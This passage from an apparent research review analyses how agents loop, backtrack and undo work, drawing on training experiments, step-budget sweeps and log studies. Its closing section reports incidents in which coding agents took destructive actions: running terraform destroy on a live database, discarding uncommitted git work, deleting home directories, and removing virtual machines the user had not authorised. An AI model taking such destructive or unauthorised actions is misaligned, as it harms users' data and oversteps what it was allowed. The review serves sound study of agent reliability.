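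In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) defined a loop more narrowly, as a repeat of an earlier tool call with the same inputs and the same result. They tested Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, and summarised the agent's history whenever it grew beyond about 4,000 tokens. The agent looped in 57.3% of tasks. Penalising each looping step during GRPO training reduced this to 15.0%.

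Their own method reduced it to 6.1% by training the model to prefer the first later action that breaks a loop over the action that repeated it. The average number of steps per task fell from 15.0 to 4.7, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%.

That small gain suggests that loops caused few of the failures. Before training, 85% of the runs with loops failed, compared with 68% of the others. If loops had caused that whole difference, removing most of them should have raised the success rate by almost 9 percentage points. More likely, the agent often looped because it was already stuck. The estimate is rough because there were only 300 test tasks. Larger models gained more from the same method. Qwen3-32B's looping rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9% of tasks and its success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, though some of that gain could come from other changes in its behaviour.

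Chen and colleagues also trained the smaller model on pairs of attempts ranked only by whether they succeeded, which reduced the share of tasks with loops from 57.3% to 34.7%. Selection for success can therefore discourage repetition without an explicit penalty, though here it worked much less well than training on the loops directly. Repetition also depended heavily on memory. When they removed the record of the agent's latest call from its history, the agent repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% with the record present.

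*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) rewards reasoning models for length but penalises repetition, so a model gains by thinking longer only if it avoids repeating itself too often. *PokeRL* (2026), which trains an agent to play Pokémon Red, penalises back-and-forth button presses but gives a small bonus for breaking out of the pattern. This would create a loophole if the bonus were larger than the penalty, because the agent could earn reward by starting and stopping loops on purpose. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses a penalty of 0.3 to discourage models from collecting partial credit by repeating early steps of a solution, but applies it only if they miss the exact answer.

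### Judging an undo by what follows

None of these experiments permanently penalizes the act of undoing. ProCredit comes closest, but the agent regains the lost reward when it redoes the work. A lasting penalty would discourage useful reversals, which some recent methods encourage. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives an agent a tool for returning to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. The instructions say that this usually takes less work than patching a bad attempt, and they require the agent to give a reason for going back.

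*Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) trains this ability. The trainer compares several continuations from the same state and rewards the agent's reflections on an abandoned path according to how much progress the agent makes afterwards. In the date program, an agent that returned to library A after learning why C failed could earn reward by getting further than before, while one that had learned nothing would have no such advantage. This separates thrashing from useful revision better than counting steps does, but the trainer has to restore earlier states and run extra continuations from them. Doing so at every turn would again cause the rapid growth in attempts that Liu and colleagues describe, so the method is practical only if the trainer branches at a limited number of points.

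## Test runs that vary the step budget

In a budget sweep, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks several times, allow it a different number of steps each time, and compare the success rates. The agent stays the same throughout, unlike in the training experiments, which changed the reward and then examined the resulting agent.

### Reading a sweep as a slope

Let S(T) be the share of tasks that the agent passes with a budget of T steps. If it wastes k steps and ends up where it started, it has T − k steps left, so its thrashing loss is

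S(T) − S(T − k).

This is the slack formula with a measured success rate in place of F, so nobody has to guess how much task lengths vary or how often finished work passes. Suppose an agent passes 50% of its tasks with 30 steps and 58% with 40. Wasting ten steps of a 40-step budget would then lower its pass rate by 8 percentage points. Likewise, if the agent has a 30-step budget and already wastes ten steps, eliminating that waste would raise its pass rate by about 8 points.

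The estimate holds only for the budgets that the sweep covers. Wasting ten steps of a 20-step budget leaves ten, so estimating the loss requires a run with a budget of 10, which a sweep from 20 to 40 steps doesn't include.

The estimate also assumes that the wasted steps do no damage and that the agent works the same way under every budget. The second assumption is doubtful whenever the agent knows its limit. If it doesn't, there is little need to test several budgets, because testers can run it once with a generous budget and count how many successes came within 20, 30 or 40 steps.

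### Six models under three budgets

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 computer tasks in which other agents' reports conflict with the evidence. For example, one agent reports that a software update succeeded while a dashboard shows failures, and the agent under test has to find out which is right and repair the system. The reference solutions take between 7 and 18 steps, with an average of 10.3, so the standard budget of 20 leaves about ten steps of slack on a typical task and two on the longest. The agents know the budget.

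The table shows the percentage of attempts that ran out of steps and the percentage that passed. The last column gives the pass rate predicted by the slack formula, which is based on the assumption that a larger budget lets more attempts finish but doesn't change how often finished attempts pass. For example, Gemini 3.6 Flash finished 75.3% of its attempts with 20 steps and 99.7% with 40, so its pass rate should rise from 18.5% to 18.5 × 99.7/75.3, or 24.5%.

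| Model | Out of steps at 20 | Out of steps at 40 | Passed at 20 | Passed at 30 | Passed at 40 | Predicted at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 25.2 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 25.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 20.7 | 21.3 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 24.7 | 0.3 | 18.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 40.7 | 2.5 | 20.3 | 26.0 | 27.2 | 33.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66.8 | 19.2 | 12.8 | 19.0 | 29.2 | 31.2 |
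| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.2 | 44.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 15.6 |

The prediction is within about 2.6 points for every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. When its budget doubled, that model finished 229 more attempts but passed only 41 more tasks, or 18% of the extra finishes. With 20 steps, 34% of its finished attempts had passed. An agent is often struggling when an attempt runs long, and in that case the simple formula overstates the value of the last few steps.

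Claude Opus 5 reached the 20-step limit in only three of its 600 attempts, so extra steps could directly turn at most three failures into passes. With a budget of 40, it passed 11 more tasks. The other eight or more must come from chance or from the agent working differently when it knows it has more steps. Chance is enough to explain them, because each pass rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. At a budget of 30 or 40, wasting ten steps would lose this agent little or no reward.

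With a budget of 20 steps, the same waste would probably lose the agent a lot of reward. Its median attempt took 11 steps, so ten more would push at least half of its attempts past the limit. Its successful attempts were probably shorter than average, since it passed 32% of the tasks with short reference solutions and 14% of those with long ones, but many of them would still fail. An agent that rarely hits its limit can therefore start hitting it often if it wastes a few more steps per attempt.

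Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the 20-step limit in 535 of its 600 attempts and failed all 535. It passed 18 of the 65 attempts it finished, or 28%, about the same rate as Claude Opus 5. This comparison somewhat overstates Gemini's ability, because the tasks it finished in time were probably easier. With a budget of 30 steps, wasting ten would lower its overall pass rate from 10% to 3%. With a budget of 40, wasting ten would lower it from 13% to 10%.

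According to Lai and colleagues, much of the extra budget went to rereading files, repeating commands that didn't exist and long deliberation. If half of the agent's steps were waste throughout, eliminating that waste would be like doubling its budget from 20 to 40 steps, which raised its pass rate from 3% to 13%. With 20 steps and low reasoning effort, the same model passed 13.5% of the tasks, almost exactly the same rate. The match may be a coincidence, since less deliberation could also change the quality of the agent's decisions.

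### Reaching the limit without thrashing

Gemini 3.8 Flash also ran out of steps in most attempts at a budget of 20, but its loss from ten wasted steps would grow with the budget, from 6.2 points at 30 steps to 10.2 points at 40. The exponential example can't produce this increase, but a distribution with a peak can, if many attempts need between 30 and 40 steps. When Lai and colleagues gave the model 60 steps, it passed 30.7% of the tasks and ran out in only 3.3% of attempts, so it would lose just 1.5 points even if it wasted 20 steps.

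Lai and colleagues interpret these long attempts as thorough investigation, in contrast to the loops of Gemini 3.5 Flash. An agent has to inspect the conflicting logs and find the decisive image before it can safely repair anything. As support, they cite a 21% fall in the cost per solved task, from $4.44 to $3.50, when the budget doubled from 20 steps to 40. But in their published figures, the cost per solved task for Gemini 3.5 Flash fell much further, from $39.54 to $8.69. This cost falls whenever extra steps turn enough failures into passes, however the agent used its earlier steps, so someone has to look at the actions themselves to tell investigation from looping.

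GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate in the main comparison and also made long attempts, which is a better reason to doubt that long attempts mean thrashing. Lai and colleagues gave it a budget of 40 steps. It averaged 26, ran out in 1% of attempts and passed 28.7% of the tasks. It opened 9.7 items per task, compared with 3.0 for Claude Opus 5. A 20-step limit would have cut off more than half of its attempts unless it had worked faster.

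A tight step limit can reverse a ranking. Gemini 3.7 Flash beat Gemini 3.8 Flash by 7.5 points with 20 steps and by 7.0 with 30. With 40 steps, 3.8 Flash led by 2.0 points, which could be chance. It led by a clearer 3.5 points when Lai and colleagues compared its 60-step run with 3.7 Flash's 40-step run. A trainer who used the 20-step limit would give more reward to 3.7 Flash, the quicker agent, even though the slower 3.8 Flash solves more tasks with enough steps.

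An agent can run out of actions without undoing any work. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on MedAgentBench-v2, where an agent works with simulated patient records and has at most eight actions per task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 failed most often by running out of actions on two types of task whose searches return records one page at a time. Suppose the records fill six pages and the task then needs three more actions. Even an attempt that undoes nothing needs nine actions and fails, so the thrashing loss is zero.

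Perhaps a narrower search would have fitted within the limit. Moll and colleagues tried six methods that turn an agent's past experience into written guidance for later attempts, and none taught the agents to avoid exceeding the limit on these tasks. If every attempt at a task exceeds the limit, the agent has no successful attempt to learn from.

### Where extra steps stop helping

In other sweeps, extra steps helped a lot at first and then very little. *ReflexGrad* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5 on 134 ALFWorld household tasks. The agent succeeded in 56.0% of them with a limit of 5 steps, 76.1% with 10, 88.1% with 15 and 90.3% with 20. Wasting five steps would therefore lower its success rate by 20.1 percentage points at a budget of 10, 12.0 at 15 and 2.2 at 20. The last drop is barely larger than the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was 2.0 points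 at a budget of 15.

With an exponential distribution, every five extra steps would divide the loss by the same number. Here the first five divide it by 1.7 and the next five by 5.5, so the tail is thinner than exponential. More steps would not fix most of the remaining failures. Kadu and Krishnan examined 33 failures of a smaller model and traced 21 to missing knowledge, such as which appliance heats food.

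Some of the steps in this sweep go to useful changes of plan. The agent scores its own progress, and after five low scores in a row it stops, diagnoses the problem and writes a new plan. In one example, it has to heat a tomato and put it in a cabinet. It tries the stove, works out by the fifth step that it needs the microwave, and finishes at step 11. A limit of 10 would have made this run fail. A limit of 5 gives the agent almost no chance to act on a new plan, which probably explains part of the steep rise between 5 steps and 10.

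In *EmbodiedCLBench*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) controlled slack more directly. They mapped the possible states of simulated household tasks and computed the shortest path to each goal. They then set the budget to the length of that path plus a fixed number of extra steps, which are the slack. The harder tasks need at least 12 steps, and the standard budget allows three more.

| Preparation | Passed with no extra steps | Passed with 3 extra steps |
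|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8% |
| Written summary of two easier tasks | 7% | 33% |
| Full record of two easier tasks | 15% | 44% |

An agent that was given three extra steps and wasted them all would lose 29 points if it had the full record, 26 with the summary, and 8 with no preparation. Picking up an object takes three steps in this environment (walking to it, looking at it and lifting it), so an agent that picks up the wrong object uses all its slack before it can put the object back. Success kept rising as Huang and colleagues increased the allowance to six steps, and rose faster for the prepared agents.

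The better-prepared agents lose more here because they come closer to finishing. The unprepared agent fails 92% of these tasks even with the extra steps, so it has few successes to lose. Earlier, improving the agent reduced the loss because it increased the slack under a fixed budget. When the budget is always three steps above the minimum, improvement can't add slack. It raises the loss because it turns attempts that would have failed anyway into narrow successes.

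Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Trials and Errors*, tested a simulated robot arm that places objects in a cupboard and updates its own model as it learns from failed placements. It placed 51.5% of the objects with a limit of 30 steps, 60.0% with 50, and slightly fewer, 59.4%, with 100. By these figures, wasting 20 of 50 steps would lose the arm 8.5 percentage points, while wasting 50 of 100 would lose it nothing.

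Hong and colleagues suggest that a generous step limit leads the agent to explore aimlessly and gives early mistakes more time to cause further problems. This would fit the earlier calculation, in which each wasted step carries a small risk of a permanent error. But a drop of 0.6 points is too small to distinguish from a plateau without repeated runs. If permanent errors caused the whole drop and the agent used all 50 extra steps, the risk would be only about 0.02% per step.

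Coding agents show a similar levelling off. In Together AI's tests, DeepSWE gained little from a context limit above 32,000 tokens. With a limit of 64,000, the agent could therefore waste up to half its tokens and lose only that small gain, as long as the wasted work did no damage and the leftover text didn't confuse it.

Gupta and colleagues tested only two settings on Terminal-Bench-2, the usual limits and no limits. Removing the limits gained roughly 5 to 10 percentage points, which is the most that agents could have lost to cutoffs because of waste already in their attempts. This upper bound doesn't cover waste that agents might add, or work that they damaged by undoing it.

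### More steps for an agent that is stuck

Hong and colleagues also tripled the step budget of a simpler agent, which couldn't compare possible actions in advance or learn during the task. Its average success rate on long household tasks went from 8.79% to 8.46%. With the larger budget, it kept returning to the same states and repeating placements that had already failed. The full agent succeeded in 33.65% of tasks with the original budget.

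Going by the slope, the simpler agent lost nothing by repeating itself, because it would have failed even with three times as many steps. This is right if stopping the repetition only frees up steps that the agent then spends on the same failing approach, but not if the fix also removes whatever caused the repetition. The 25-point gap between the two agents only roughly indicates how much that could matter, since the full agent is better in other ways too.

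Gemini 3.5 Flash is a less extreme case. It still ran out of steps in 44% of attempts at a budget of 40, and some of those attempts might never have finished, however large the budget. For an agent like this, a budget sweep gives a fair estimate of the reward lost to a few more wasted steps, but it could greatly underestimate how much the agent would gain if it stopped getting stuck.

### From a slope to a training signal

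If reward fell steeply as steps were wasted, training would have a clearer signal against wasting them. Suppose Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes wasted ten steps during training under a budget of 40, with the same tasks and pass-or-fail scoring. The loss of 10.2 points would reach twice its standard error after about 140 attempts with the wasted steps and 140 without. For Claude Opus 5, it would take about 9,200 of each, assuming its measured difference of 1.3 points is accurate.

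But nobody trained the agents on these budgets, so the sweeps can't show what the agents would learn from them. Selection strength also depends on how often an agent thrashes, which success rates don't measure. Under a tight limit, an agent might stop undoing its work, or it might save the same number of steps by skipping a final check. Lai and colleagues found that even the strongest models skipped more than 58% of the required closing actions, such as releasing a shared lock, although they rarely ran out of steps. An agent that hurried could easily skip more.

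The slope would also flatten if training made the agent faster. And the lost reward may not affect the training update at all. DeepSWE's developers masked attempts that hit a limit, so that agent could show a steep slope in a test even if hitting a limit brought little or no penalty in training.

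## Records of how often agents undo their own work

Researchers can use a budget sweep to estimate how much reward an agent would lose by wasting steps, but to find out how often it wastes them, they have to search logs of past runs for work that the agent undid. Several studies of such logs find more reversals or loops in failed runs than in successful ones. A hard task can cause both reversals and failure, so this finding doesn't show that the reversals caused the failures.

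### Distance from a working fix

Gupta and colleagues collected about 154,000 runs by 38 models. On the benchmarks where agents repair existing software, the researchers rebuilt the agent's code after each edit and compared it with fixes known to pass the tests. Most of these fixes came from the runs. On SWE-bench Verified, 21 models attempted each task five times, which produced at least one working fix for 474 of the 500 tasks. For the other 26, the researchers used the benchmark's own fix.

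The distance is the share of the nearest known fix's changed lines that are still missing from the agent's code. It starts at 1 and reaches 0 when a whole fix is in place. Backtracking is the current distance minus the smallest distance so far. Suppose the only known fix for the date program changes ten lines.

| After edit | Correct lines in place | Distance | Best so far | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
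| Start | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second edit removes three correct lines, so backtracking rises to 0.3. The third restores two of them, which leaves the agent 0.1 short of its earlier best. Gupta and colleagues average backtracking over a model's successful runs at each point between start and finish. They also report a simpler figure, the share of edits that increase the distance, excluding edits that don't change it. In this example, it is one edit in four.

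### Equal pass rates, unequal backtracking

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both pass 80.8% of attempts on SWE-bench Verified, but average backtracking peaks at 0.014 for Opus and 0.047 for Gemini. Backtracking in a single run can't exceed 1, so at Gemini's peak at least 4.7% of its successful runs had lost some of their progress. Both peaks are low partly because in most successful runs (70% for Opus and 77% for Gemini) the agent wrote the whole fix in a single edit.

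For some of the models, the table shows the share of edits that moved away from a fix, again counting only successful runs. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder benchmark that needs larger changes.

| Model | Edits away, Verified | Pass rate, Verified | Edits away, Pro | Pass rate, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | 0.9% | 76.8% | 0.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 80.2% | 0.5% | 59.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.2% | 72.6% | 1.0% | 46.4% |
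| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.3% | 88.8% | 0.8% | 68.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4% | 80.8% | 0.4% | 57.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 9.6% | 77.6% | 5.9% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 80.8% | 1.7% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.9% | 78.3% | 2.7% | 49.4% |

If backtracking lost agents much reward, models that backtrack more might pass less often. The correlation between backtracking and pass rate is about +0.4 across all 24 models with figures for SWE-bench Verified, and about −0.45 across the 17 models on Deep-SWE, whose tasks need larger repairs than those in the other two benchmarks. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, and models differ in many other ways that affect their pass rates.

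The rates are much lower on SWE-Bench Pro, and on Deep-SWE they range from 0.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. The rate can be lower on bigger tasks even if agents undo just as much work, because it is a share of all edits. An agent that writes a one-edit fix, reverts it and writes it again moves away from the fix in one of its three edits. If the fix takes 20 edits and the agent reverts and rewrites one of them, the share is one in 22.

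The strength of the training push against reversals depends more directly on the share of runs that contain one. Among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, that share was 36% for Gemini 3 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.2-codex. The earlier expression for the push, q(1 − q)L, gives 0.23L for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.02L for GPT-5.2-codex. If each reversal lowered the reward equally for both models, training would push about 12 times as hard against the habit in Gemini 3 Flash. The two shares are upper estimates of how often the models thrash, because they include useful reversals.

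### Two ways to abandon a correct fix

In one of those useful reversals, Gemini 3.1 Pro undid its own change and found a second bug. The task was to repair a function in astropy, an astronomy library. The agent's first edit, 13% of the way through the run, matched the benchmark's fix. It then tried a more demanding example and got a suspicious result. At 27% it restored the original file to see how the unfixed code behaved, and discovered that another function was scrambling an array. It repaired that function at 61% and later put its first fix back, so the distance went from 1 to 0, back to 1, then to 0.5 and finally to 0.

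The hidden tests covered only the first bug, so the agent would have passed if it had submitted after its first edit. The detour improved the code but could not raise the score. The thrashing loss was zero because the agent restored the first fix before the run ended. If the budget had run out before then, the loss would have been 1.

Gemini 3 Flash did something similar with a much worse result. Its task was in Django, a framework for building websites, and its first edit exactly matched a fix that 22 successful runs had used. Almost halfway through the run, it replaced this edit with a more complicated check that shared only one of the fix's twelve changed lines. It made three more edits, never returned to the first version, and failed. A larger budget would have helped only if the agent had identified its earlier version as better.

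The published backtracking rates leave out this run because it failed, along with every other reversal that ended in failure. Those would include the ones that lost the most reward. So the rates can show that agents often recover from undoing their work, but not what share of reversals they recover from.

The rates also depend on how an agent undoes its changes. Agents sometimes shelve their changes with one git command, test the original code, and bring the changes back with another. Gupta and colleagues don't count this as backtracking, but they do count the same kind of experiment when the agent restores the file outright, as the astropy agent did. A separate tally of explicit undo commands ranked the models in nearly the same order, with 14.0% of edits for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.7% for Opus 4.6 and almost none for the GPT models. This agreement supports the original count, although the tally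 doesn't distinguish experiments from changes of mind.

The distance measure would miss much of the thrashing in the library example. Suppose the known fixes for the date program include one with each of the three libraries. An agent that switches from library A to C to B and back to A is at distance 0 after every completed swap, so the measure shows backtracking only while a swap is half finished. It detects lost progress better than it detects an agent that can't choose between good solutions, which is what circular preferences would produce.

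### More reversals in failed runs

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, studied failed runs as well as successful ones. They ran two coding agents, each with four models, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 4,000 runs in all. They checked a sample by hand for wasteful patterns, then wrote rules to find the same patterns in all the runs. One pattern is edit reversion, in which an agent reverts an edit it successfully applied. Reversion was more common in failed runs, though they give its frequencies only in a diagram.

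"Successfully applied" means that the editing tool accepted the change, not that the change was right. In their example, an agent edits a file at step 14, sees tests fail, and restores the original at step 17, which looks like a sensible response to new information. An agent that starts with a bad idea will often have to revert it and is also more likely to fail, so reversions could be more common in failed runs even if every one helped.

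In the most extreme run in the study, an agent using Devstral-small, a fairly small open model, tried 183 times to replace some text in one file. Every attempt failed, and the run ended when it reached its $2 cost limit. The agent never undid any work. Liu and colleagues classify this as an unresolved retry, which they define as several failed edits in a row to the same file with no later success. This definition excludes agents that eventually get the edit right, so some of the association between unresolved retries and failure follows from the definition itself.

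They also found that runs generally became longer and more repetitive as tasks became harder, with difficulty measured by how long the tasks take human developers. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded more often than weaker models but also showed more of some inefficient patterns, such as viewing the same file repeatedly. They attribute this to its tendency to reason at length before producing a solution.

### How much of the gap is difficulty

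Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, published enough detail to estimate how much difficulty contributes. Their system, TraceProbe, applies fixed rules to logs, and they used it on 2,500 runs by five combinations of agent software and model on SWE-bench Verified. Three of the rules concern repetition:

- A search loop is at least ten searches or file reads in a row, with no edit or test between them.
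- Re-read churn means reading the same file at least three times within ten actions without editing it.
- Tool oscillation means reading a file, editing it and reading it again, at least twice, where each edit either fails or is later overwritten.

All three patterns were more common in failed runs. But they were also more common on tasks that take a human developer over an hour, and those tasks made up 20% of the failed runs and only 5% of the successful ones. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, shows how large the overall gap would be if a pattern were equally common in failed and successful runs at each of three levels of difficulty.

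| Pattern | Successful runs | Failed runs | Gap in points | Gap expected from difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 41.1% | 56.1% | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| Re-read churn | 34.0% | 44.7% | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| Tool oscillation | 5.0% | 8.8% | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Difficulty accounts for about 40% to 50% of each gap. The true share is probably higher, because tasks vary a lot within each of the three broad difficulty levels, and a task that is easy for people can be hard for an agent. The rest of the gap is an upper bound on the effect of the patterns themselves only if nothing else, such as a bad first idea, makes some runs both more repetitive and more likely to fail.

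Shu and colleagues then applied the same rules to 1,330 runs on SWE-Bench Pro. Search loops were again more common in failed runs, but tool oscillation, the pattern closest to undoing one's own work, was now more common in successful ones. Only about 64 runs contained tool oscillation, so this reversal could be chance. Search loops have the most stable link to failure, but by definition they contain no edits, and so no undone edits.

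### Comparing runs at the same task

Difficulty matters less when researchers compare runs on the same task. Shu and colleagues paired failed runs with successful runs by a different agent and recorded where the two diverged. In every pairing of agents, failed runs differed from successful ones more often in which files they searched, read or changed than in how stable their edits were. Unstable editing, which includes quick rewrites and repeated failed actions, distinguished the failed run from the successful one in 15% to 44% of comparisons.

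Even that overstates the importance of unstable editing, because successful runs can have it too. For two agents both using GPT-5.4, the figure was 37.6% when the compared run had failed and 31.4% in a broader set of comparisons not limited to failures. For two agents both using Opus 4.6, the figures were 15.4% and 13.2%. The two sets of comparisons may differ in other ways, but they suggest that unstable editing is only slightly more common in failures when the task is the same.

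Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, removed differences in difficulty by giving GPT-4o the same simulated puzzle, a lockbox, 210 times. The lockbox has four moving parts, some of which block others, and the agent has 20 steps to move a particular one. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever a sequence of at least three actions appeared twice in a trial. Success rates were lower where more trials contained loops, with a correlation of −0.69. The agents usually broke out of a loop eventually, but often ran out of steps before solving the puzzle.

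The slack formula predicts this for a tight budget, but the correlation exaggerates the effect of loops. A failed trial always lasts 20 steps, while a successful one can end much sooner, so a sequence would be more likely to appear twice in a failed trial even if loops did no harm.

In the experiment, the researchers sometimes told the agent the opposite of what its last action had done. When they did this 40% of the time, the success rate rose from 23% to about 66%, apparently because the false reports helped the agent stop repeating itself. But the share of trials with loops, about 80% with accurate reports, fell by only about a quarter. Even if every trial that no longer had a loop had gone from certain failure to certain success, this would explain only about half of the improvement. The remaining loops may have become shorter, or the false reports may have helped in another way, such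 as by making the agent try more combinations.

Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by interrupting the loops. They built a monitor that warns an agent when it repeats itself, stays too long in one phase of the work or skips a phase such as testing. They tried it on 86 cases in which an agent had repeatedly shown such problems. The share of runs with repeating cycles fell from 100% to below 10% for all three models, and the number of solved cases rose from 9 to about 19.

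The rise in solved cases probably overstates the monitor's benefit, because cases run without the monitor had to meet a stricter standard. They counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all of its repeated problem runs, and there were at least two per case. An agent that succeeds 34% of the time would pass two independent runs in only 12% of cases. For DeepSeek-R1, the model with the largest improvement, the success rate rose from 11.8% to 35.3%, so the stricter standard could explain nearly all of the rise. It probably explains less than that, because an agent that solves a task once is more likely to solve it again. The size of the benefit is still unclear, and some of it may come from the reminders to run tests.

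The runs also became much shorter, with Devstral-small's average falling from 99.5 steps to 39.6. The stricter standard doesn't affect this comparison, but the monitor deletes some of the offending steps from the log, which may exaggerate the drop. Warnings can probably remove a lot of repetition, but these results don't show how much reward the agents had been losing to it.

### Waste in runs that pass

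Repetition often loses no reward. *AgentLens* (2026), which examines how coding agents reach correct answers, identified 122 runs that it calls lucky passes, in which the final code is correct but the process scores badly. They made up 0.5% to 23.2% of successful runs, depending on the model. In one common type, the agent reaches a correct fix through repeated, poorly connected attempts. Lucky passes with blind retries wasted an average of 11.4 steps, compared with 2.7 in runs with an ideal process.

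Under pass-or-fail scoring, those 11.4 wasted steps did not affect the scores of the runs that contained them. These runs can't show how many other runs failed because they wasted as many steps. Task difficulty also matters, because ten tasks account for 63% of the lucky passes.

Pass rates also give very little information about how an agent works. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, compared 60 pairs of models that used the same software and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed measurably on at least two of six features, such as the number of actions and the number of tests run. Two sets of runs by the same agent differed this much only 6.4% of the time. They didn't measure reversals, but they counted unproductive actions, meaning those after the last useful edit or passing test.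 Raising the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from low to very high increased its actions per run from 31.3 to 54.4 without adding unproductive ones, so a longer run isn't necessarily more wasteful.

The equal pass rates of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are solid evidence that two agents can reach the same score with different amounts of backtracking, but they don't show that backtracking is harmless. Unlike Terminal-Bench-2, SWE-bench Verified doesn't set a time limit for each task, so both models could undo work with little risk of a cutoff. Gemini might also have passed more often than Opus if it had backtracked less.

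Even a substantial loss from reversals could go unnoticed in pass rates. If each run with a reversal were 10 percentage points less likely to pass than it would have been without one, and 36% of Gemini 3 Flash runs and 2% of GPT-5.2-codex runs contained one, reversals would lower Gemini's pass rate by 3.6 points and GPT's by 0.2. Gemini 3 Flash actually passes 1.5 points more often than GPT-5.2-codex, and the two pass rates don't show whether its lead would have been larger without the reversals.

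Gupta and colleagues have five runs for every model and task, and comparing runs within each set of five would remove differences in model ability and task difficulty. A bad first idea can still lead to both a reversal and a failure in the same run. To rule that out, researchers would have to choose at random which runs include a reversal, for example by restoring an earlier version of the code partway through and letting the agent continue.

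## Reports of undone work that could not be recovered

Gemini 3 Flash could have rewritten the correct Django fix it replaced, because the old version was still in its history. But a user's unsaved edits or a live database may have no other copy. Several reports from 2026 describe agents that destroyed such data while cleaning up.

### A cleanup that reached the live database

The most detailed account is *How I Dropped Our Production Database* by the engineer Alexey Grigorev, who writes as alexeyondata. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a state file. That file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform treated his existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again.

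1. Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to delete only the new duplicates.
2. The agent started deleting them with AWS's command-line tool.
3. Grigorev copied over his old Terraform folder so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live system behind his online courses.
4. The agent got stuck and switched to Terraform's destroy command, reasoning that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly.
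5. The command deleted the live database, network and servers.

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and course rankings, and its automatic backups disappeared with it. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop, and Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run the commands.

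The agent made a single mistake and did not thrash between keeping and deleting the duplicates. It had a good reason to remove them, but it was wrong about what the state file contained, so more stable preferences would not have helped.

### Work that nobody had committed

Version control protects only committed work, meaning work saved to the project's history. In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes an agent that divided a large restructuring job among several subagents in one folder. The subagents overwrote each other's edits. The agent then reportedly tried to recover with git commands that discard uncommitted changes, which wiped out earlier work and some project files that nobody had committed. It rewrote the lost work, using many tokens, and left the project only partly rebuilt.

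Of these incidents, this one is the closest to thrashing, because the agent destroyed work and then redid it. But the cause seems to have been poor coordination, since nothing in the account suggests that the agent kept switching goals. The account comes from one user's bug report. Cursor's staff did confirm a simpler case, reported in *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, where the agent removed a user's uncommitted changes with a single command.

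Undoing and redoing can also be harmless unless something interrupts it. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, sometimes deleted a file and created it again when an edit failed to apply. This normally ends with the right file in place. But if the agent stops after the deletion, or the second edit fails too, the file is gone. Each cycle carries a small risk of the kind represented by *d* in the destroyed-work formula.

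### The wrong folder and the wrong machines

In July 2026, users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Willison (2026) quotes an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This mostly happened when users had given the agent full access and turned off the sandbox, which normally confines the agent to certain folders.

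In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a subagent doing a cleanup task for the investor Matt Shumer filled in the wrong location for HOME and ran a single command to delete everything there. By the time Shumer stopped it, it had deleted most of the files in the directory.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar error inside the company. A user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their running processes and forcibly removed working folders. The agent later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of the machines might be lost.

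### Which copies survived

Users got their work back when the agent's command had left a copy untouched. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that in November 2026 Claude deleted the law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach, still had them.

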